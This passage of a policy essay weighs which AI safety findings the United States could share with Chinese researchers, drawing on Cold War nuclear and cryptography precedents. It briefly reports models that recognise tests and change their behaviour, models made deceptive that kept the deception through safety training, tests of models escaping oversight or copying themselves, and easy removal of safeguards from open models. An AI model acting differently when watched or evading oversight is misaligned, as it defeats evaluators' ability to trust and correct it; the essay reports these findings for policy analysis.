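Most of the topics they consider safe are about governance, including how companies assess risk before releasing a model, what countries have learned from regulating AI, and how to keep dangerous systems from spreading to third countries. This is close to what Bucknall and colleagues call protocols, and to RAND's advice to stay off technical subjects. But Guest and Williams would also allow technical discussion in fields where they expect small capability externalities:

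- Multi-agent safety aims to keep AI systems safe when they interact with one another. It deals with the interactions and does not try to improve any single system.
- Power aversion means training systems not to acquire money or influence beyond what a task needs. A system with this restraint may be less capable, because it will hold back on tasks that require a lot of influence.
- Anomaly detection looks for signs that a system is behaving strangely or has received an input unlike its training data. It may even slow a system down through false alarms.

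The case for sharing multi-agent safety research may be weaker than it used to be. In 2024, few companies relied on groups of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus, deploying agents had become a major focus of the industry. A method that stops agents from interfering with each other could now improve a commercial product, so its capability externality has probably grown.

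In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) instead chose topics by looking for overlap between American and Chinese governance documents. Overlap is a reason to expect a useful conversation, but it doesn't make the technical details harmless.

### The parts of an evaluation

The American group can't use either study to decide what to do with its pathogen test, because "evaluations" is too broad a category. A test has a result, a design, questions and an elicitation method, and these differ greatly in how much capability they would give a recipient.

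The result carries the least capability, because nobody can improve a model just by learning that another model scored 62%. It can, however, reveal how capable the tested model is. The Shanghai laboratory could have found the score for itself if anyone can use the model, but if the model is unreleased, the laboratory may learn from the score how far ahead an American company is.

The design covers what the test measures, whom the testers compare the model with, and what counts as success. Much of this is ordinary scientific method, such as giving beginners the same task with and without the model's help. The sensitive part is the reasoning about which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, because the test will concentrate on those. The group could explain how it compares beginners without naming those steps.

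Research on how to keep models from recognising tests looks especially suitable for sharing. Some models now detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour. The Singapore Consensus cites Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, which found that its evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the alignment of a version of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 because the model so often remarked on being tested. Every tester needs ways to remove the cues that reveal a test, and it is hard to see how removing them would make a model more useful to its owner.

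Sharing a test's questions is riskier than sharing its design, since developers can train models on the questions. If the group would rather not run the test for the Shanghai researchers itself, it may eventually be able to use a secure computing environment that allows testing while keeping the test data private. Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of such environments.

The elicitation method is the part closest to capability, because the prompts, tools and retraining that testers use can also improve a product. But readers need to know about elicitation to interpret a score, because a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard. The Singapore Consensus therefore recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the kind and amount of effort, for instance whether the testers retrained the model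 and how many attempts it had, but withhold the prompts and training data. Readers could then judge whether the score was likely to be too low, though they could not repeat the test exactly.

What a test measures also matters. Guest and Williams separate offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, from evasive ones, which would help a model escape human oversight. They would share technical details only about tests for evasive capabilities. Testers often strengthen a capability in order to measure it, and a rival could use a stronger offensive capability against the country that supplied the method. It is harder to imagine a rival attacking anyone with a model that escapes its own developer. By this standard, the pathogen test is a poor candidate for sharing, but Sheehan ranks tests for both pathogens and evasion among the most valuable things to share.

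Guest and Williams allow an exception if a rival seems likely to cause an accident and unlikely to use the capability on purpose. They also admit that tests for evasion carry some risk. Their example is work by METR, an American evaluator, on whether models can copy themselves and operate alone. The same methods could help anyone build better agents, and many more companies want to do that now than in 2024.

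### Training methods, interpretability and safeguards

Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of a capability externality, but do not rate training methods as an area. A finding about RLHF might concern how to collect people's ratings, how to turn them into a training signal, or how to stop a model from exploiting mistakes in them. All of these help a developer steer a model, and a model that does what its users want is a better product. RLHF may also make a model more competent, because people usually prefer competent answers.

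Basic RLHF has been public for years, so the only real question is whether to share improvements to it. Evidence that a method fails is much safer to share than a better method. Guest and Williams mention an experiment in which researchers made language models deceptive, and standard safety training did not remove the deception. A developer in Shanghai can learn from this result not to rely on that training alone, but not how to build a stronger model.

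An interpretability finding usually describes how a model represents something or carries out a task internally, and may come with tools for looking inside other models. It can raise performance by showing where a design is wasteful. RAND mentions more efficient designs as one result, and Guest and Williams think safety-motivated interpretability work helped researchers increase the amount of text a model can handle at once. Neither estimates how often such gains occur. Most findings probably carry almost no capability and an occasional one carries a lot, which makes it difficult to write a rule for the whole field.

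The safest interpretability findings to share are probably narrow ones, such as a way to detect one kind of deception in a model that anyone can download. A general account of why some model designs waste computing power would be riskier to share, especially for a government that restricts chip exports.

Safeguards rarely improve a model's performance, since most of them block or slow something down. They affect capability indirectly, because a company with a reliable monitor can release a model it would otherwise have held back, or put it to more demanding uses. Filters, like training methods, can also be used for censorship.

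The other danger is that a detailed account of a safeguard's weaknesses would help people get around it. Researchers can still share general lessons. The Singapore Consensus reports that users can remove the safeguards on openly released models relatively easily, and that careful filtering of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. These findings help developers decide where to put their effort without revealing how to defeat a particular product. Researchers can send the details of a working attack privately to the developer who has to fix it. They can also share methods for testing monitors, which Bucknall and colleagues consider less risky than methods for testing the models themselves.

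### Incident reports and the security of weights

Bucknall and colleagues discuss incident reporting and the security of model weights only as subjects for common standards, so findings in these areas need to be considered separately.

An incident report describes what happened, which system was involved, what caused the failure and what stopped it. It contains little that would improve a model, unless it explains the cause by detailing how the developer built the system. But it may disclose an unreleased capability or a weakness that someone could exploit. A shareable version would give the type of failure, its severity and the kind of safeguard that failed, and leave out the technical details of the system. Public incident databases rely on news articles, so even brief reports of unpublished cases could add to them.

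Research on securing weights is unusual because it carries no capability itself but can still lead to the largest possible transfer. Knowing how a company protects its weights may help a thief steal them. Guest and Williams therefore suggest that the details of how developers secure their weights may be too risky to discuss. Bucknall and colleagues agree that a company's own measures must stay secret, but think countries could develop common standards, as they have for cryptography, and ways for outsiders to check a company's security without seeing the weights. Such standards would help less where a developer publishes its weights, as Z.ai did with the model that helped Hugging Face.

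### Whether safety scores follow capability

So far the comparison has relied on argument. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safetywashing* that argument is a poor guide to how safety and capability are related. They tested the relationship by comparing scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability.

They started with models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking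 matched the capabilities ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 40% as low. In the results below, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
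| --- | --- |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not flattering the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous biological knowledge (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. A company could therefore raise its "safety" scores by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

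Ren and colleagues asked whether more capable models get better safety scores, but someone deciding whether to share a safety method needs to know whether the method makes models more capable. Their results are still useful for that decision. A high correlation between safety scores and capability is a reason for suspicion, because a method that raises TruthfulQA scores, for example, may simply make models more accurate. Even when the correlation is low, a method might add capability, since a technique that reduces flattery might also improve reasoning. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the technique and compare its general performance.

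Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a good safety benchmark because a company cannot improve its score just by making a model more capable. The strong negative correlation between capability and the biology score is less reassuring for an exporter, because it means a test of hazardous knowledge is also a rather good test of general capability, with more capable models tending to get lower safety scores.

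The models in that study are now old, and it left out interpretability because the field had no well-established benchmarks. Later studies have mostly found that safety does not simply rise with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separated honesty, meaning whether a model states what it believes, from accuracy. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a correlation of 87.3%) while honesty fell (−59.9%). *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models would use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of general quality.

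The pattern continues in recent models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models handle human rights in people's lives, scored 15 models. GPT-6.1-sol was the most capable by a wide margin, but it was hardly any safer than Kimi-K2.6, which was far less capable on the same test. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and slightly lower on safety.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer on long tasks, is a counterexample. Models that followed instructions better generally behaved more safely, especially among proprietary systems. But the openly released models acted on unchecked assumptions and were easy to steer into causing harm.

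Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers score safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe records of agents' actions from unsafe ones. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model flags with the share of flagged records that are unsafe. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. When Wang and colleagues instead counted how many safe records each model correctly passed, the correlation fell to 0.16.

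F1 also has a more basic flaw, because a model can score well by labeling every record "unsafe". If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, that model scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, so it would score 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a strong trade-off between two kinds of safety in seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 when they used 18 models. A government could easily get a rule about sharing wrong if it relied on one correlation from a handful of models.

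*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how AI agents fail, contains more encouraging evidence for sharing. It reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general gains in capability would predict. At least some safety methods therefore have an effect that greater capability alone does not. The direct test is still needed to show whether they also raise capability.

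### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula can show how these considerations fit together:

value of sharing = (1 − p)(B − C) − E

Here p is the chance that the recipient would soon have the finding anyway, B is the safety benefit, C is the harm from the capability it adds, and E is the harm from the secrets exposed in the process. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

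Suppose B is 10, C is 4 and p is 0.8. The first part of the formula is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the American group shares a finding in a carefully edited paper that exposes few secrets, with E at 0.5, sharing is worth +0.7. If it explains the same finding in a long private meeting that exposes more, with E at 2, the value is −0.8.

In the formula, a high p reduces the benefit of sharing as well as the harm. If p were 0.2 instead of 0.8, the first part of the formula would be 4.8, and even the indiscreet meeting would be worthwhile at +2.8. If C is larger than B, a high p makes sharing less harmful but never makes it beneficial. People who argue that secrecy is pointless because China will make the same discoveries have therefore shown that less is at stake, but they still need to show that the benefit of sharing exceeds the harm.

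We can't calculate p, but some evidence bears on it. The Singapore Consensus estimates that openly released models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. China also has its own testing programmes. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, invited Chinese companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July. So p is probably high for ordinary test designs, but it may be much lower for an unpublished elicitation method. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "soon", since RAND thinks that a lead of a few months could matter.

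B depends on whether the danger would cross borders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a rival losing control of AI that far exceeds human ability, so every state has a reason to spread solutions to alignment. That would make B very large for a method that worked. But B is zero if the recipient never uses the method, and the formula has no term for adoption.

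The formula also leaves out how safer systems might change China's behavior. If they led China to riskier uses, as RAND fears, a real improvement in safety could increase the total risk. Subtracting C from B also assumes that accidents and deliberate attacks can be measured on one scale, as Sheehan's rule of thumb does. A certain small loss and a tiny chance of catastrophe can have the same expected value. The formula also omits what the American group might learn from Shanghai in return, and what happens if the finding reaches a third party.

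Finally, the formula treats each exchange separately. Ten briefings that each expose a little could together reveal how an unreleased model works, and a group that scored them one at a time might approve all ten.

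## What Cold War exchanges shared and withheld

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety while threatening each other with nuclear war, as RAND, Bucknall and colleagues, and Siddiqui and colleagues all point out. People who want American and Chinese researchers to cooperate on AI safety often cite this precedent. But the Americans and Soviets shared much less than this suggests, and an American attempt to do something similar with China ended in accusations of espionage.

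### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. Early PALs worked like combination locks. Soldiers could hold the weapon but could not arm it until their superiors sent the code.

Washington first wanted the locks for nuclear weapons it had placed with its own NATO allies in Europe. Documents at the National Security Archive show that officials feared an ally might seize a weapon or a psychotic person might try to fire one. President Kennedy halted further deployments until there were plans to install the locks. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 1962), he ordered them for all the weapons in NATO commands.

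An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as deadly, so the United States also wanted the Soviet Union to have locks. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the Americans shared the basic design with Moscow in the early 1960s. Some of this happened in public, as when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in December 1962. The Americans withheld the details of their warheads and of how the locks fitted into them. The Soviet Union later put blocking devices on its own weapons, though it is hard to tell how much the American disclosures influenced them.

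China asked for the same help two decades later and did not get it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, tells the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited China's nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. The Chinese asked him for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. The Department of Energy refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

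Agnew thought this very short-sighted, and the legal argument looks weak. The treaty forbids helping countries that lack nuclear weapons to make them, but China had tested its first bomb in 1964. By 1994 Hecker and colleagues at Los Alamos thought Russia might have given China the help instead.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By 1988 neither country had ratified it, because the US government said it could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

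The usual way to measure a distant test is to record the seismic waves and convert their magnitude into an explosive yield:

magnitude = A + B log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B come from past explosions of known size, and the bias correction allows for differences in the rock. In *The Politics of Verification* (1993), van der Vink and Paine explain that hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a Soviet test of the same size looks larger. When the Americans set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, the formula based on Nevada gave 300 kilotons. To correct for Soviet rock, the Americans needed the true yields of some Soviet tests, which only Moscow could supply.

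President Reagan preferred another method, CORRTEX. Technicians put an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials and many American specialists thought seismology was good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *May Set Precedent on Verification*.

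The two governments agreed to try the methods on each other's nuclear tests. Specialists from their weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the project that followed as these scientists' first chance to work together. Soviet technicians were in Nevada from April 1988. Both teams measured an American test there on 17 August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

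Each side gave the other access to a test site and showed how its own instruments worked. The Soviet Union also supplied the yields of five past tests. Neither side had to reveal how its bombs worked, because the instruments measured only the explosion's effect on the surrounding rock. A White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988) called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive, but the method did require the host to reveal the bomb's position, including where it sat inside its container. A one-metre error in the distance between cable and bomb changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

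The results embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX measured their own test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic equipment measured it at 140. The US government claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a true yield of 140 kilotons could give a reading from about 108 to 182, and the CORRTEX result did not prove a violation. The US government said that the test had been within the limit, and the Soviet government did not object. The Senate unanimously approved the treaty in September 1990.

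Van der Vink and Paine think the dispute over measurement was largely an excuse. By combining several kinds of waves, seismologists could already estimate yields much more accurately than the government admitted. If Z independent methods are each accurate to within a factor of K, together they are accurate to within a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods that are each accurate to within a factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX, given instruments inside the Soviet Union and a few known yields.

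But CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, since someone has to dig the hole beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote that some people in the government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed a complete ban on testing. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that wanted a ban, but the official had no such motive. The experiment helped get one treaty ratified, though it may also have delayed a better one. AI negotiators could likewise delay a better agreement if they spent years perfecting a way to check something that hardly mattered.

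Export controls had already prevented a simpler kind of verification. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk to monitor Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union agreed. After the Soviet Union intervened in Afghanistan, the United States tightened the technology controls meant to protect its security and decided it could not send the equipment.

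Some participants thought the personal contacts mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists. Hecker wrote in Physics Today's *Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* that the meetings "cracked open the door to future scientific collaboration". But DeVolpi (2012) pointed out in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy* that the American weapons laboratories had systematically opposed such diplomacy during the Cold War.

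### Fusion

At a 1958 conference in Geneva, American, British and Soviet scientists presented previously secret work on using magnetic fields to control fusion, the reaction that powers the sun. They did not discuss the design of hydrogen bombs. The United States also kept much of its research on laser-driven fusion secret until the 1990s, because the physics was closer to that of a weapon.

In 1968 Soviet physicists announced that their T-3 tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, had reached much higher temperatures than Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted this because the Soviet team had measured the temperature indirectly. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet programme, agreed to let British scientists check.

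The British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow in 1969. It shone the laser through the hot gas and measured how much the electrons changed the colour of the scattered light. Fast electrons change it more than slow ones, so the spread of colours gives the temperature. That November, Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the Soviet claim was right and the temperature was around ten million degrees.

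The British contributed a measuring technique and the people who knew how to use it, while the Soviets gave access to their machine. Neither side gave away a weapon, but the exchange spread capability by convincing other laboratories that the tokamak was the design to copy. Princeton soon converted its main fusion machine into one. An AI test score could have the same effect if it confirmed that an unusual way of building models worked, because a rival would then know which approach to fund.

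Few people minded in this case, since a working fusion power station was decades away. Rivals later pooled their money as well as their results in ITER, an experimental reactor in France whose members include the United States, Russia and China. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of sharing costs that are too high for one country, but note that it is nine years late and private companies may overtake it.

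### The American and Chinese weapons laboratories

Chinese scientists began visiting Los Alamos in 1978, at first to see its unclassified work on nuclear physics and energy. The visits soon brought Chinese and American weapons scientists together. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University whose work for the Chinese weapons programme was little known even in China.

The Americans learned a lot. In 1990 five of them toured the Chinese test site and other weapons facilities. Only two were weapons scientists; the other three worked in intelligence, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew it. When Chinese weapons officials asked four years later to see the Nevada test site in return, the Department of Energy refused.

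China held things back too. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues spent a week with Chinese weapons scientists at their main centre in Mianyang. The hosts spoke quite openly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but did not mention that they were conducting a nuclear test that week.

Hecker returned with a list of subjects the two sides might work on together, including basic science and the safety of nuclear weapons. Most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about China's links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The State Department limited the first projects to preventing proliferation and keeping track of nuclear material, and a group from six government bodies supervised them.

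Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998, which showed Chinese officials how to combine locks, sensors and accounting systems to stop anyone from stealing nuclear material. Los Alamos hoped this would build enough trust to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves, but the programme ended before that happened.

### The Cox Report and the dispute over leaks

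The investigation that ended the programme began in 1998, when the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether two American companies, Loral and Hughes, had given China missile technology while using Chinese rockets to launch their satellites. That October the committee widened the inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead, and some information about six others.

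The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. After press reports of spying at Los Alamos, the laboratory fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. China broke off contact with the American laboratories.

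A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence. By Hecker's account, it found that China had obtained secret warhead information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended a separate study of scientific contacts, because such contacts might help with safety and nonproliferation. Scholars at Stanford University said that some of the Cox Report's important facts were wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted.

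None of this shows that the exchanges leaked warhead designs. The informant came forward two years before the joint projects began, so those projects cannot have been the source. The earlier visits could have been, but Hecker says nobody has ever proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. He is not neutral, because he ran the laboratory and helped create the programme. The separate study the Jeremiah panel wanted would have been better evidence. Investigators had faced the same problem in 1982, when the Corson report tried to work out how much technology was leaking to the Soviet Union through open science.

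Hecker does think that China learned how American laboratories worked, a claim that is more believable because it does not help his case. Chinese scientists wanted this knowledge more than they wanted particular secrets. Visitors learned how Americans organised research, and scientists who returned from American universities knew how to check computer models against experiments. China later rebuilt its weapons institute along similar lines.

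This was a transfer of tacit knowledge, and it supports the House Select Committee's argument that a visitor learns more than a reader. But much of that knowledge came from universities, and the United States had publicly described its approach to maintaining weapons without testing. Ending the exchanges did not stop China from advancing, and Hecker now considers it competitive with the United States in most of the relevant technologies.

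The break reduced what the Americans could see. Attempts to restart the programme failed because General Qian Shaojun, who ran Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter saying that the past exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. Officials in the George W. Bush administration would say "legal" but not "beneficial". Meanwhile, the Chinese weapons institute kept working with Russian laboratories, mostly on science relevant to weapons and much less on security.

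Civilian cooperation recovered. American laboratories helped protect radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. Universities could do things that the laboratories could not, and *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020 on subjects such as terrorism. These links have since weakened. According to NTI (2026), rivalry has derailed official contact on nuclear security, though experts met unofficially at the training centre in July.

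### Ding's explanation

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers an explanation for why the Soviet Union got help with the locks on its nuclear weapons and China did not. Rivals often have a reason to share safety technology, since an accident could hurt them both, but whether they manage it depends partly on how complicated the technology is.

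A simple device is easy to share because a general description is enough. Soviet engineers who heard that a weapon could have a coded lock, or permissive action link (PAL), could design one for their own weapons without the Americans revealing anything about the inside of a warhead. Later PALs were more sophisticated and more closely tied to the workings of the weapon, so explaining them properly could reveal its design.

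Complex devices also depend on tacit knowledge. Engineers may need to work together for months before the recipient can build and trust one. That gives the donor more chances to reveal a secret by accident. The recipient has to expose weaknesses in its own weapons, and might also worry that a foreign lock contained a hidden off switch. Scientists who already know each other can manage these risks better, because they have some idea of what the other side needs and which questions to avoid.

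RAND, drawing on the same history, says that earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on PALs. It says a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances favoured sharing.

The Soviet case fits the part of the argument about simplicity very well. It offers less evidence about personal ties, because scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories did not work together until 1988. Other scientists and officials had met before then, but a public speech does not require much trust.

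China is a more awkward case. There was some contact, since Agnew had just walked through the tunnels of China's test site when Washington refused its request for PALs. The official reason was legal, but the main obstacles in the 1990s were fear of espionage and China's dealings with other countries. A complicated lock would have made those fears worse, but officials might have refused a simple one too.

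The work on nuclear material is better evidence for Ding's argument. Keeping track of plutonium and uranium takes instruments, procedures and trained people with a lot of tacit knowledge, so China could not have learned it from a speech. From 1984, American specialists lectured in China and Chinese scientists trained in the United States. By 1994, five of the Chinese scientists had completed long stays at American laboratories, and they went on to form the core of China's system for accounting for nuclear material. China acquired this complex technology because people from the two countries spent years working together.

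Russia in the 1990s followed a similar pattern. American and Russian weapons scientists had met through the Joint Verification Experiment, and after the Soviet Union collapsed they worked together to secure Russian weapons and material. But the chaos in Russia gave both governments an unusually strong reason to cooperate, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from the earlier friendships.

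RAND says American officials also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to readiness, increasing the overall danger. That fear was unrelated to how hard the lock was to explain. Ding's theory is therefore a good guide to whether a country *can* share a safety technology without giving away too much, but a poorer guide to whether it will want to. There are too few cases, all of them shaped by politics, to measure how much complexity mattered.

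The theory suggests that the American group with the pathogen test should first send a general explanation. Chinese evaluators are skilled enough to build their own test from a good idea, as Soviet engineers could build their own lock.

### Where AI differs

Governments owned the nuclear laboratories and could decide what their scientists said, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. These companies have commercial secrets to protect and may not care much about the national interest. Sharing by companies can go wrong, as it did after a Chinese rocket carrying a Loral satellite crashed in 1996. Loral's engineers took part in a review of the failure, and investigators later said that China had gained a "significant benefit" in making its rockets more reliable, which could also help its missiles. The advice on why the rocket crashed resembled safety advice, but it also transferred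 capability. Loral paid a $14 million fine and Hughes paid $32 million.

However, private groups have sometimes managed exchanges that governments would not. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Soviet Academy of Sciences began a project to place seismic instruments near each other's test sites. A project document held by the Federation of American Scientists says the partners saw no need to wait for a treaty. The following year, fourteen American scientists went to the Semipalatinsk area and set off chemical explosions with Soviet colleagues to test the instruments. The same partners also ran an experiment in the Black Sea. Columbia University describes it as a test of whether radiation detectors could help verify limits on nuclear weapons aboard ships.

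The NRDC had no product to protect, so it is an imperfect model for an AI company. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that companies do cooperate with firms in rival countries when it benefits them, for instance to make their products work together. A safety exchange between companies would need a similar practical benefit and clear limits on what the engineers could discuss, like those Loral's engineers needed.

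Another difference is that software is easy to copy. Even after the Soviet Union had the idea of a PAL, it had to design the lock, manufacture it and fit it to each weapon. Someone who receives the code for an AI safety method may be able to run it the same day and pass it on to anyone. The sender cannot take the code back, and if the method turns out to improve capability, everyone with a copy can use it for that immediately.

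Because AI safety methods are easy to copy, their benefits also spread faster. A good way to detect deception in a model could reach every developer in a week, while fitting locks to thousands of warheads took years. An AI group can also share a description without the code, just as the Americans described PALs to the Soviet Union and left the engineering to the Soviet side. This offers less protection when a skilled programmer or an AI system could write the code from the description in an afternoon, and coding agents have made such cases much more common than they were for PALs. Sharing only a description still keeps the sender's other secrets out of the exchange, but it may leave the recipient little work to do.

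The most serious objection to the comparison is that a PAL does not make a bomb more powerful, while some AI safety methods, such as RLHF, also make the product better.

Nuclear weapons also had safety features like that. Modern warheads use explosives that are unlikely to go off in a fire or a crash, and designers have to build the warhead around them. In 1994 Chinese scientists told Hecker that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. The researcher Hui Zhang has since found that the test during Hecker's visit demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later made it possible to put several on one missile. Chinese scientists did demonstrate the safer explosives in July 1996, but the same series of tests also gave them smaller, lighter weapons. American and Chinese scientists had barely begun to discuss this kind of safety when the exchanges ended.

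So the nuclear precedent supports sharing AI safety methods that developers can separate from the model, such as ways to report incidents or check how much computing power a company used. It gives much less support for sharing new training methods. Even a separable method can lead to more dangerous use, as the Americans feared in Pakistan. Judging that risk requires asking what the recipient would do with a system it trusted more.

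## The fundamental research exclusion and the publication of results

American officials could describe permissive action links in public because their government had decided to release the idea. Researchers outside government who want to publish a pathogen test rely instead on the fundamental research exclusion. Under this rule, information falls outside US export controls if it comes from research that is intended for publication and the researchers have accepted no secrecy restrictions. President Reagan adopted the principle in 1985, after years of argument over whether the government could stop scientists from publishing unclassified work.

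### The cryptography disputes

In 1977, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium that included papers on powerful new encryption methods when it received a letter warning that presenting them might break the Arms Export Control Act. The writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only a home address but worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the IEEE went ahead anyway. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research.

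The Patent Office was more forceful. After the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device, the office ordered the inventor, George Davida, to keep the principles secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It did not give a reason or say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Both cases caused an uproar, and officials lifted the orders in 1978.

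The NSA had reason to worry that a published paper could give foreign governments codes the agency could not break, or alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It could also endanger American codes, some of which still ran on equipment from shortly after the Second World War. But American businesses also needed good encryption, and Wallerstein noted that too much secrecy could leave them open to sabotage.

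In 1980 the dispute spread to research grants. Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest had asked the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund work on cryptography. The NSA reviewed their proposals, decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they talk to it about funding instead. The NSF funded both of them, but required Adleman to show it any results that might need classifying and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them.

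A study group that included the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review and proposed that authors voluntarily send the NSA their manuscripts when submitting them to journals. By 1982 the agency had handled about 46 papers this way. It found security problems in two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The agency still feared that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through. Davida, the group's only dissenter, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

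The arrangement worked partly because the field was small. A few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA had the expertise to judge those papers. The AI safety field is far larger and more scattered, so its research would be much harder to review this way.

### The Corson report

In August 1982 the Defense Department intervened just before an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew about 100 unclassified papers. A National Academies panel was already studying how to reconcile open science with national security. Its chair was Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, and its members included a former director of the NSA. The following month, the panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report.

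The panel found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of Western technology and that some of the losses had damaged American security. But officials could not show it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The panel was confident that equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade had done more harm. It acknowledged that the Soviet Union might still be trying to exploit American universities, despite the lack of evidence.

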